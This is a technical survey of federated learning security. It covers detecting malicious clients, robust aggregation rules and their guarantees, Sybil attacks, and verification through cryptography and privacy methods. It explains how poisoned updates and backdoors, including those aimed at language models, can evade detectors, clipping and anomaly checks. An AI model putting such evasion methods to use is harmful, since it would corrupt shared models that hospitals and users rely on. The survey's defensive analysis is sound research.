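Han and colleagues tested the method on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and text prediction on Shakespeare. The attackers sent random weights, set all weights to zero, trained on flipped labels, or tried to replace the global model with one containing a backdoor. With 4 attackers among 10 clients, the first stage correctly detected whether an attack was under way in at least 93% of rounds. In the main comparison, with 1 attacker among 10 clients, final accuracy was close to that of a run without attacks and higher than with five older defences.

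The 93% covers only random weights and model replacement, which are the kind of drastic changes the first stage is built to notice. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and to turn the model that far from the last global model, an update has to be at least 87% as long as the last global model. A client that trains normally on flipped labels may never set off the alarm. The final accuracy under label flipping could therefore be good partly because one such client in ten can do little damage.

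### The three-sigma rule that cannot fire

Han and colleagues say their second stage applies the "3σ rule" that about 99.7% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Applied literally to ten clients, it would never remove any of them.

Suppose nine clients have a score of 1 and the tenth has a score of 11. The mean is 2. The squared deviations are 81 for the outlier and 1 for each of the others, 90 in total, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. The outlier is 9/3.16 = 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. If its score were 1,001, both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would be a hundred times larger, and the result would again be 2.85. In general, one value among n can be at most (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean, so a three-sigma rule needs at least 11 clients before it can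 fire. Several attackers hide each other even better:

| Deviating clients among 10 | Most standard deviations above the mean that all of them can reach |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

The published method avoids this problem because it uses a λ below 3. Han and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 3 with 4 attackers among 10 clients and found that 0.5 worked best. This is consistent with the table, since no λ above 1.16 can catch all four attackers. At 0.5, the method removed all 400 malicious submissions and no honest ones in the random-weights test. For label flipping, they raised λ to 2, which can catch one attacker among ten clients but not two equally distant ones.

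When nobody is attacking, a false alarm in the first stage combined with a low threshold excludes many honest clients' contributions. If honest scores are normally distributed, 31% of them exceed μ + 0.5σ. Han and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error rate that falls rapidly as λ grows. The limit is 0.15% at λ = 3, but 70% at λ = 0.5, the value they use.

attestedFL has a similar problem. Its first test uses a bound of four standard deviations, which no client can reach unless there are at least 18. One of the experiments, on travel data from Montréal, had 10. The rule is also stated inconsistently: the text excludes clients that fall below the bound, while the formula accepts only those. With ten clients, one reading would accept everybody and the other nobody, so the accuracy gains that Al Mallah and colleagues report must come from some other version of the rule. Using the median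 instead of the mean, and typical distances from the median instead of the standard deviation, would avoid the difficulty, because one extreme value barely moves either.

### Free-riders look like model clients

A free-rider that returns the global model unchanged gets the best possible scores from CustodianFL, with perfect similarity to that model in the first stage and a distance of zero in the second. The 2023 paper lists clients that submit models without training among its adversaries, but none of its four attacks imitates this behaviour. Al Mallah and colleagues say they do not detect a client that always agrees with the global model, because it does not stop the model from learning. Such a client would also cause no suspicious change in the error rates that BaFFLe's voters check.

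Exact copies of the global model are easy to reject, but requiring a minimum distance from it would also exclude honest clients whose data the model already fits. Free-riders who disguise their copies, for example by repeating the global model's last step, are even harder to detect by looking for disagreement with the global model, because their updates resemble normal progress. Similarity tests help when several free-riders submit the same made-up update, but they can penalise an honest client whose update a free-rider has copied. In FoolsGold, the two updates would have a similarity of 1, and both would lose their weight.

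The detectors in this section test whether an update is unusual or harmful. A free-rider can send an update that is neither, so comparing updates exposes only careless free-riders.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients deviate, and a detector catches 95% of them with a *false rejection rate* of 1%, meaning it wrongly rejects 1% of honest contributions. On average, it will flag 9.5 deviating clients and 99.9 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged clients are deviating. If 3,000 of the 10,000 clients were deviating, the same detector would flag 2,850 of them and 70 honest ones, and 98% of its alarms would be correct. Laboratory tests often resemble the second case. Dou and colleagues, for instance, make 30% of clients malicious by default.

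Requiring two alarms in separate rounds would raise the 9% to about 90% if the errors were independent. But an honest client with rare data is likely to set off the alarm again for the same reason, and a phone might not take part in another round.

A false rejection rate of 1% is also optimistic. Dou and colleagues ran seven existing detectors on 100 honest clients with moderately heterogeneous data and no attacker. On CIFAR-10, FLAME flagged 43% of the clients, FLDetector 35% and FLTrust 18%. DeepSight flagged none on CIFAR-10 and 7% on FEMNIST. Dou and colleagues' own detector, SafeFL, reconstructs an artificial data set from the sequence of early global models and compares how well the clients' models perform on it. One variant of SafeFL flagged no clients on CIFAR-10 or FEMNIST.

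Some caution is needed with these figures. A second variant of SafeFL flags every client whose error on the artificial data is above the median, so it should flag about half of them, yet Dou and colleagues report that it classified 94% of clients correctly when all were honest. In the tests with attackers, the columns for false alarms and missed attackers match the overall accuracy only if their headings are swapped. Even if the figures are only roughly right, the error rates for FLAME and FLDetector are far too high for routine use.

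The effect of these errors depends on how they are distributed among clients. If FLDetector's 35% fell on clients at random, each would lose about a third of its rounds, whereas if it always fell on the same clients, a third of the participants would never influence the model. An average over all rounds cannot distinguish these cases, but with heterogeneous data the second is the greater worry. Valadi and colleagues warn that removing many outliers every round can permanently shut out underrepresented clients with unique data. Fung and colleagues saw this happen to one client when they tested FoolsGold on network intrusion records, with each type of intrusion held by a single client. FoolsGold wrongly classed an honest client as colluding with a lone attacker and reduced the honest client's weight, which made the model worse at recognising that client's type of intrusion.

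Dou and colleagues limit the damage by ignoring a flagged client for only one round. FedVal adjusts the weight given to each client to help groups that the model serves badly. In one test, this raised accuracy on underrepresented classes from 32% to 53%. The server needs examples from those groups to do this.

### When the client knows the detector

Most published detectors use a fixed statistic, which an attacker can learn from the paper. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, regard this as the basic weakness of the approach, since an attacker who knows the statistic can keep it within the normal range while pursuing its goal. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* argues that attackers cannot know its threshold in advance because it depends on the current round's updates. They can still know what the server is measuring, however.

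The evidence is mixed. Valadi and colleagues cite a review that found the theoretical guarantees of two well-known outlier defences did not hold against the best attacks, even when only 10% of clients were malicious, and later work that also got past FLTrust and FoolsGold. BaFFLe did better. When attackers had tuned their backdoor to pass its test on their own data, the voting clients and the server together caught every attempt, while the server alone missed a third of the attempts in two of three settings. Andreina and colleagues attribute this to the voters' data, which the attacker cannot see. However, the number of attempts was small, and the attacker did not know even roughly what the voters' data looked like.

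In 2023, Han and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt. In the 2026 version, they replaced the last global model, which every client knows, with a reference that the server estimates from the current round's submissions. When 40% of clients were adaptive attackers, accuracy again stayed close to that of a run without attacks. But the paper does not describe the adaptive attacks, so it is difficult to tell how strong the attacks were.

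A fair defence of filtering is that most deviations are not designed to evade it. A broken machine may simply return random weights, which these methods catch almost every time. Filters also make attacks less efficient. Fung and colleagues note that when false identities vary their updates to avoid looking alike, those updates move the model less towards their shared goal. Al Mallah and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to show steady progress in every round has less freedom to do harm. This defence is convincing for gross faults but weaker for consistent faults such as inverted pixels, which are present from the first round.

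### Have researchers overrated the detectors or the attacks?

According to recent evaluations, researchers test both attacks and defences under convenient conditions. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and about 40% used simplistic attacks such as flipping labels. They retested three representative defences under more demanding conditions and found that such choices had led to wrong conclusions about robustness. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences, notes that researchers often test defences against data poisoning and defences against altered updates only on the kind of attack each is meant to stop, although a server does not know which kind it will face.

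Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue, by contrast, that idealised tests often overstate the danger. When they repeated well-known attacks with clients that differed in speed and connection as well as data, the results became unstable and varied between data sets. Several attacks that had seemed reliable lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance, which would expose them.

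Chen and colleagues also point out that many attack papers assume a fixed number of attackers in every round, although servers choose clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 into a round. They also calculate that, because each client has a 10% chance of selection, an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a probability of only 0.001%. That figure applies to one particular client. An attacker with 10 clients has at least one in a given round 67% of the time, and in five consecutive rounds 13% of the time.

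Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. Only 3 offer any defence against poisoned updates, and all 3 rely on Krum or similar rules for combining updates robustly. Companies therefore appear to agree with Chen and colleagues, or at least to have other priorities. Random selection hinders attackers, but it also leaves FLDetector and attestedFL with hardly any history to examine when a client takes part in one round out of ten, or only once.

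## If deviation cannot be detected, how can training survive it?

A server that cannot tell which clients deviated can still combine updates in a way that limits how far any one client moves the model. This is called *robust aggregation*. The server has to enforce the limit when it combines the updates, because Byzantine clients can ignore any instruction to shorten long updates, add noise or clean their data. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) builds its algorithm on this assumption. Honest clients shorten their gradients and add noise to protect their own privacy, malicious clients may send anything, and the server filters the updates it receives.

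Data poisoning is a partial exception, because the attacker may control a phone's data without controlling its software. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that capping how much data each client contributes was highly effective against data poisoning. An unmodified app can apply that cap on the phone, but an attacker who has rewritten the app can ignore it.

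Without any limit, a single client can take over the training. Client A in the running example had to know in advance what B and C would report to cancel their updates. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) shows that a client can cancel the others' updates one round late without that knowledge. The client subtracts the previous model from the new one to get the sum of all updates, removes its own update from that sum, and adds the negative of the remainder to its next update. Of the other clients' updates, only those from the final round remain in the finished model. The attack requires a server that simply adds up the updates and clients that take part in every round, as hospitals usually do.

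### Five updates, five rules

Suppose five equally weighted clients report changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.8 to a single parameter. The mean of the first four is 0.3. The fifth raises it to 1.0, and that client could have produced any other mean by reporting a different change.

*Norm clipping* scales every update longer than a threshold τ down to length τ, keeping its direction, and then averages the updates. With τ = 1, the fifth client's 3.8 becomes 1 and the average is 2.2/5 = 0.44. The average stays between 0.04 and 0.44 whatever the fifth client sends.

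The *median* is the middle value, 0.3. The *trimmed mean* drops the m largest and m smallest values, where m is the number of Byzantine clients the server expects, and averages the rest. With m = 1, it gives (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.37. In a model with many parameters, the server applies either rule to each parameter separately.

*Krum* selects one client's entire update. If the server expects q Byzantine clients among n, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. Here each update has two such neighbours. The total is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for the update of 0.2, 0.05 for 0.1 and for 0.3, 0.25 for 0.6, and 22.49 for 3.8, so Krum returns 0.2.

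Now suppose the fifth client is an honest children's hospital and its 3.8 is correct. The server receives the same five numbers and computes the same results, but the right answer is now 1.0.

| Rule | Result | Error if the fifth client is malicious (right answer 0.30) | Error if it is honest (right answer 1.00) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Norm clipping, τ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
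| Median | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

No rule can avoid both errors, so choosing a rule means choosing which error to risk. The median and Krum discard almost all of the children's hospital's contribution.

These rules can fail even when no client stands out. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider an odd number of honest clients that each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. They also trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. All 16 clients were honest and held the same mix, but each used only one image per step. With the median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the combined share of the two most common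 digits. Larger batches solve this problem when all clients hold the same mix of data, because the batch averages become more alike. They do not help when clients hold different data, for example because one hospital treats only children.

### Clipping around the last result

Norm clipping measures the length of an update from zero. If honest updates are all close to 10, the threshold has to be at least 10 to leave them intact, and an attacker can then send −10, which is 20 away from everyone else. *Centred clipping*, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi propose in the same paper, measures from a reference point v instead, normally the combined update of the previous round:

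new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is client i's update and ‖xᵢ − v‖ is its distance from the reference v. If v = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 in the example, the five differences are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and 3.5. The rule cuts the last one to 0.5, so the differences add up to 0.5 and the new v is 0.3 + 0.5/5 = 0.4. No client can move v by more than τ/n, or 0.1, in either direction.

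The children's hospital loses most of its influence under centred clipping but keeps some. In the earlier test with rare digits and no attackers, this rule lost no accuracy, while the median and Krum lost a great deal. Its weakness is that someone has to choose τ, and the right value depends on how much honest clients differ. Karimireddy and colleagues found that simple settings worked well in their tests, but they leave automatic adjustment as an open problem.

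### Averaging over time and within groups

Raynal and Troncoso's experiments showed that small errors that stay within the limit in each round add up. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in *Learning from History* that this accumulation is unavoidable for any rule applied to each round in isolation. In the worst case, such a rule leaves a permanent error proportional to the share of Byzantine clients and to the variance of honest gradients, even if all clients draw on the same data.

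Their remedy is *momentum*. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = (1 − β) · gₜ + β · mₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Suppose honest gradients scatter around the true gradient with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts its own by a constant 0.5. Nobody could notice this shift in a single round. But averaging ten independent honest gradients reduces the standard deviation to 0.32, while the attacker's shift remains 0.5.

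Clients compute the momentum, but the defence does not depend on attackers doing so. Momentum makes honest clients' updates vary less, which makes it harder for an attacker's update to pass as honest. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every robust rule, and centred clipping with momentum came close to a run without attackers under the strongest attacks. The method needs clients that return round after round, because a phone that takes part once has no past gradients to average. The proof also requires the Byzantine clients to stay the same throughout training. If a different group can misbehave in every round, the permanent error returns for every algorithm.

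Momentum removes random scatter but not lasting differences between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing* to handle these differences. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. For example, if clients report +1 and −1 equally often and the groups are pairs, about half the pairs average to 0, a quarter to +1 and a quarter to −1, so the median of many such averages is almost certainly 0, the correct value.

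The drawback is that one Byzantine client can spoil its whole group. With 5 Byzantine clients among 25, pairing produces 13 groups, of which up to 5 are spoiled, so the Byzantine share rises from 20% to as much as 38%. Pairing still improved accuracy in the tests. When some digits were rare and there were no attackers, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6% for the median and from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum. When five clients copied an honest one, Krum's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.2%, still far below that of plain averaging.

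### What a robustness guarantee promises

A typical guarantee compares the rule's result x̂ with x̄, the mean of the honest updates:

expected value of ‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

Here δ is the share of Byzantine clients, ρ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and c is a constant that depends on the rule. The permitted error is zero if there are no Byzantine clients or all honest updates are identical. Otherwise it grows with both the share of Byzantine clients and the differences between honest updates.

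For centred clipping, *Learning from History* proves the guarantee with a constant of c = 4,000 and at most 10% Byzantine clients. At 10%, the guarantee permits an error of √(4,000 × 0.1) = 20 times ρ, which would be useless in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. The rule performs much better in experiments, but they have not proved that it always will.

Every such guarantee also needs an honest majority. If five clients report 0 and five report 1,000, nothing in the numbers shows which five are honest, and the error can be as large as the attackers like. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that with heterogeneous data even a majority is not enough. Earlier theory assumed a fixed ceiling on how much honest gradients differ, which fails in very simple cases. If one client's gradient is w and another's is always 0, their variance is w²/4, and this grows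 without limit as the parameter w moves away from the solution. The paper therefore assumes that the average squared difference between a client's gradient and the overall honest gradient is at most

G² + B² · ‖overall honest gradient‖²

G measures the disagreement that may remain at the best model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. No algorithm can give any guarantee unless the Byzantine share is below 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B² = 0, a third when B² = 1, and a quarter when B² = 2.

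Below this limit some error remains however long training runs. For smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions with curvature of at least μ, f Byzantine clients among n can force an excess loss of at least

(G² / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

With 100 clients and B² = 2, the factor f / (n − (2 + B²) · f) is 0.17 for 10 Byzantine clients, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24. At 25, the damage has no limit. The paper also gives a training method whose error matches this formula up to a constant. However, the known rules for combining updates tolerate somewhat fewer Byzantine clients than the theoretical limit allows.

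An experiment also supports this. Ten honest clients, each with images of a single digit, trained a simple classifier alongside one to nine clients that reversed the sign of their updates. The experiment used the median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and Krum, each with an extra step that first averaged each update with its neighbours. All four methods failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine.

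These guarantees concern only the average loss over honest clients, so the model may still work poorly for some of them. The guarantees also do not identify who deviated.

### One party with many identities

The f and n in these formulas count identities, but a guarantee is useful only if it limits what one party can do. Suppose the fifth client in the example registers four more identities that all report 3.8. The median of the nine updates is now 3.8. Norm clipping limits each update to 1, but the average still rises from 0.44 to 6.2/9 = 0.69, and more identities would bring it closer to 1. A rule for combining updates cannot correct this, because all nine registrations are valid and the server cannot tell from the updates who controls them.

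The protection has to come from outside the rule. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This is easy when the participants are hospitals, but it defeats the purpose of a training run that anyone can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system keeps out false identities, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

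### How realistic are the attacks?

Researchers disagree about whether robust rules fail in practice and whether such failures matter. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cites a study by Fang and co-authors in which several of these rules did little to stop altered updates. The study's attack estimates the average honest update, reverses its direction, and scales the result to get past the server's rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later strengthened the attack by fitting the direction to the data and searching for the largest deviation that still gets past the rule.

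The trimmed mean shows why this works. If the fifth client in the example sends any value of 0.1 or less, the trimmed mean is 0.2, only 0.1 below the honest mean of 0.3. But a network may have a million parameters, and a shift of 0.1 in each adds up to a vector of length 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100, directed against what the honest clients are trying to learn.

In 2025, Khan and colleagues tested both attacks against the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients. Fang and co-authors' attack reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, accuracy was 86% to 88% without an attack. The same attack reduced it to 80% when the clients' data differed mildly and to 59% when the data differed strongly. The other, stronger attack reduced it to 51% when the data differed strongly.

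In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, do not dispute that such attacks work in the laboratory, but they argue that the attacks assume too many attackers. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The researchers estimate that phones cost about $25 each, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion, before the work of breaking into them and keeping the malicious code up to date. They consider 0.01% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who alter updates and 0.1% for attackers who only poison data. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, costing $2.5 million.

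They then measured the damage to plain averaging at those levels:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients alter updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, but the last column is hard to reconcile with that. If 50 clients take part in each round and one in 10,000 is malicious, an attacker appears in only about one round in 200, yet accuracy on FEMNIST still fell by ten points. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial product.

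They make a much stronger case for limits that need little computation. With robust rules, even 1% malicious clients reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and norm clipping protected as well as more elaborate methods. Norm clipping also did not reduce accuracy when nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest clients, norm clipping and the trimmed mean matched the 86.6% of plain averaging, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which selects several updates in turn and averages them, reached 86.2%.

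Khan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, extended the argument to a language model trained on posts from about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Fang and co-authors' attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean about 60,000 people. It had no effect on plain averaging below a threshold, which the paper gives as 2% in one passage and 5% in another. Other attacks could succeed below that threshold, because even at 2% a round of 50 clients contains one attacker on average, and a single update of unlimited size can move a plain mean anywhere.

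*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) reported that coordinated clients had defeated Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. The attacker must control several clients and know which rule the server uses, requirements the paper describes as demanding. In tests the same year, Chen and colleagues found that well-known attacks became unreliable under realistic conditions, which supports the view that the threat is less serious.

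Most of this disagreement is about phones, where the large number of clients protects the server. In a consortium of five hospitals, one compromised member makes up 20% of the clients, the share that laboratory attacks assume. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely there too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This is a reasonable argument about the members' motives and competence, but it does not cover someone breaking into a hospital's systems.

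### Why a backdoor fits within the limits

*Back to the Drawing Board* covers only attacks that lower accuracy in general, so its reassuring findings do not apply to backdoors. Limiting the length of an update restricts how much a client can change the model, but a backdoor needs only a small change to behaviour that nobody else checks.

Suppose one parameter responds only to striped backgrounds behind cars, and no honest client has such pictures, so the honest updates to this parameter are all 0. An attacker who reports 0.5 in every round stays well below a clipping threshold of 1. With five clients, this moves the parameter by 0.1 per round and by 2 over 20 rounds, because no honest update offsets it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures does not change.

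The median would stop this attacker, since the middle of five values is 0 when four of them are 0. It would also keep the model from learning about striped pictures if only one honest client had them. And in a real network, most parameters are used for many inputs, so honest updates to each parameter vary and the attacker can hide within that variation.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cites an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was checking for anomalies. The poisoned updates looked and largely behaved like ordinary ones. In another study, a single malicious update was enough to plant a backdoor. One proposed defence combines norm clipping with random noise, which the server adds to the sum of the updates to mask small hidden changes. It had some early success, but researchers later bypassed it with backdoors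 built on very unusual examples. They also showed that any model vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that cause a wrong answer, is vulnerable to such backdoors.

### When privacy hides the attacker

Clipping and noise are also the standard way to achieve *differential privacy*, a guarantee that any outcome of training would be almost as likely if one client's data had been different. A model that hardly depends on any one client reveals little about that client and gives it little influence over the result. Clipping and noise therefore improve both privacy and robustness if clients trust the server to add the noise. However, the protection weakens quickly as more clients collude, and the noise reduces accuracy to some extent.

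Privacy and robustness to malicious clients conflict if clients do not trust the server and add noise themselves. Each client then needs enough noise to hide its own update, and the same noise hides malicious updates. For n clients, the resulting error is about n times as large as with a trusted server.

Allouah and colleagues lessen this problem with noise that cancels out. Every pair of clients secretly agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its values and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 0.2 and 0.3 and their shared number is 5, the server receives 5.2 and −4.7. These reveal little about either client's value, but their sum is still 0.5. Each client also adds a little noise of its own in case other clients reveal their shared numbers to the server.

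A median of such numbers would be nearly meaningless, so the server uses a different filter. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats. It then keeps the weighted average that had the least variation. With n clients, f of them malicious, and ignoring constants and factors common to all methods, the main privacy error is 1/n² with a trusted server, (f + 1)/n² with this method and 1/n with ordinary client-side noise. For n = 100 and f = 5, these are 0.0001, 0.0006 and 0.01. With the trimmed mean in place of the new filter, the error would be f/n, or 0.05, which is worse than ordinary client-side noise without any attackers.

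In tests with those numbers of clients, the method reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as a run with a trusted server and no attackers. However, all honest clients held the same mix of data, and the privacy guarantee was very weak. Differential privacy lets the probability of an outcome change by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. The MNIST test used ε = 27.8, which permits a factor of more than a trillion.

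Secure aggregation creates a more basic conflict, because it hides the individual updates that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need. Clipping needs no comparison between clients, so each client could clip its own update before encrypting it. But a malicious client will skip this step unless it has to prove that its hidden update is within the length limit.

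## What can a client prove without revealing its data?

Most of the defences described so far need access to each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Cryptography partly solves this problem by letting a client prove certain facts about its update while keeping the update secret.

In the running example, clients A, B and C multiply their updates by their counts to get the values they report, 50, 90 and 60. Secure aggregation hides these values with random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in pairs like the noise in Allouah and colleagues' method. Suppose A and B agree on a mask of 700, A and C on 250, and B and C on 400.

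| Client | True value | Masks | Server receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | +700 + 250 | 1,000 |
| B | 90 | −700 + 400 | −210 |
| C | 60 | −250 − 400 | −590 |
| Sum | 200 | 0 | 200 |

If A enters −350 instead of 50, the server receives 600 from A and a total of −200, so the parameter falls by 0.20 instead of rising by 0.20. Without masks this update would be conspicuous. With masks, 600 looks no stranger than 1,000, because an honest A with different masks could have sent it. (Real protocols calculate modulo a large number, which makes every masked value equally likely.)

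The server can instead ask A for a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to a method that trains decision trees, lists three requirements. An honest prover always convinces the checker, a prover who convinces the checker must know data that make the statement true, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. What the server gains depends on whether the client proves something about the update, which takes fairly little computation, or about the training that produced it, which takes much more.

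### Proving that a hidden update is short

Three systems called RoFL, ACORN and RiseFL have each client prove that its hidden update stays within agreed limits, typically on its norm, or length. The client first commits to its update. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use a standard commitment of the form

C = m · G + o · H

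Here m is the secret value, o is a random number that the client also keeps secret, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group in which multiplication is easy and reversing it is infeasible. The random number hides m, and the client cannot find a different m that gives the same C. Adding the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, which the server can compare with the total from secure aggregation. If a client commits to a small number and masks a large one, the two totals do not match.

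Next, the client proves that the committed update is short enough. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the length limit is 6. The squared length is 25 and the squared limit is 36, so the client must show that the difference, 11, is not negative. It writes 11 as six binary digits, 001011, commits to each digit b, and proves that b · (b − 1) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1.

The digits are necessary because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a prime and has no negative numbers. If the prime is 101, the overlong update (5, 6) gives 36 − 61 = −25, which becomes 76. This is too large for six binary digits, so the proof fails. However, the much longer update (10, 0) gives 36 − 100 = −64, which becomes 37 and passes. The client therefore also has to prove that no entry is larger than 6 in magnitude, which is true of every permitted update. Real systems use far larger primes, but this basic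 construction still needs a range check for every parameter, which takes a lot of computation when a model has millions.

Honest clients clip their updates to the limit before committing, so they always pass.

A mismatch between the two totals shows that somebody cheated, but not who. In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out that a server that can only detect a malformed update has to abandon the round, so a single malicious client could stop training by spoiling every round. They therefore want a protocol that also removes the bad update and keeps the rest.

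### How clients check one another's hidden updates

EIFFeL does this by making the clients check one another. It uses *secret sharing*, in which a client splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. Suppose at most one of the clients holding the pieces is malicious. To share the value 7, a client picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, say 7 + 3x, and gives four other clients its heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. One height reveals nothing about the value, because a line through that point can have any height at x = 0, but any two heights determine the line. If the second client falsely reports 25, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four, so the server can recover the 7.

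With m malicious clients, the line becomes a random curve of degree m, and m + 1 pieces determine it. The standard decoding method can correct m false pieces out of n only if n is larger than 3m, so it can tolerate false pieces from fewer than a third of the clients holding them.

Each client shares its update this way, together with a proof that the update passes a public test. The other clients check their pieces of the proof, and the server combines the results. The clients then add their pieces of the accepted updates to get pieces of the sum, and the server learns only the sum. EIFFeL can use any test built from additions and multiplications with public settings, not only tests of norms. For a test with M multiplications, a false proof passes with a probability of at most (2M − 2)/F, where F is the number of different values the arithmetic uses. With a million multiplications and F around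 2⁶⁴, this bound is about one in nine trillion.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 clients, 10% of which sent poisoned updates, and it was as accurate as one trained without poisoning. Each round took 2.4 seconds, which is fast enough for practical use, at least for a small model.

The guarantee assumes that every honest client's update passes the test. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by saying that a client can run the public test itself and has no incentive to take part if its update fails. If the test is biased against a hospital with rare patients, the cryptography enforces that bias. They also assume that the server's operator wants bad updates removed, but they don't trust the operator to respect the clients' privacy.

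### Tests that use other clients' data or updates

EIFFeL checks each update on its own, so it cannot run the median or Krum, which compare updates with one another. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, add that EIFFeL needs public data to choose the test's settings, and that good public data may not exist or may go out of date. Their system instead tests each update on other clients' private examples.

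One method uses *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), in which several machines calculate jointly on inputs that none of them can read. Clients split their updates and a random sample of their training data into pieces and send these to the machines. If at most m clients are malicious, the machines draw a committee of 2m + 1 clients for each update. They then test the update on each member's data, for instance by measuring the updated model's accuracy, and use the results to set the update's weight. Most members of every committee are honest, so false test data cannot decide the outcome alone. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, each committee has 21 members, so testing all 100 updates takes 2,100 tests per round. Additions on split data are easy, but multiplications take more work, and a neural network's calculations are largely multiplications.

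Choi and colleagues report that SLVR beat earlier methods by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew the defence. It also adapted when clients' data changed, for example from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, where earlier methods lost 30% of their accuracy or stopped making progress. SLVR requires more than half of the computing machines to be honest. Raynal and Troncoso's objection also applies, since honest committee members may mark down a useful update from a children's hospital if none of them has data on children.

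*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) applies existing robust rules to encrypted updates. Clients encrypt their updates so that several servers can calculate with them, and privacy holds unless all the servers collude. Comparing and sorting encrypted numbers is very slow, so the clients first multiply their updates by a common random number that they receive only in encrypted form. The servers compute the scores, decrypt these disguised values, and sort them in the ordinary way.

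This works because multiplying numbers by a common factor preserves their order. For the five updates in the previous section, the totals that Krum compares were 0.05, 0.02, 0.05, 0.25 and 22.49. Multiplied by 40, they become 2, 0.8, 2, 10 and 899.6, and the second is still the smallest. But the multiplication also preserves ratios, so anyone who sees these numbers learns that the fifth update is extremely unusual. Kasyap and colleagues demonstrate the method with Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, among others. They report that it runs up to 10 times as fast as ELSA and up to 100 times as fast as Prio, two earlier systems that also divide trust between servers.

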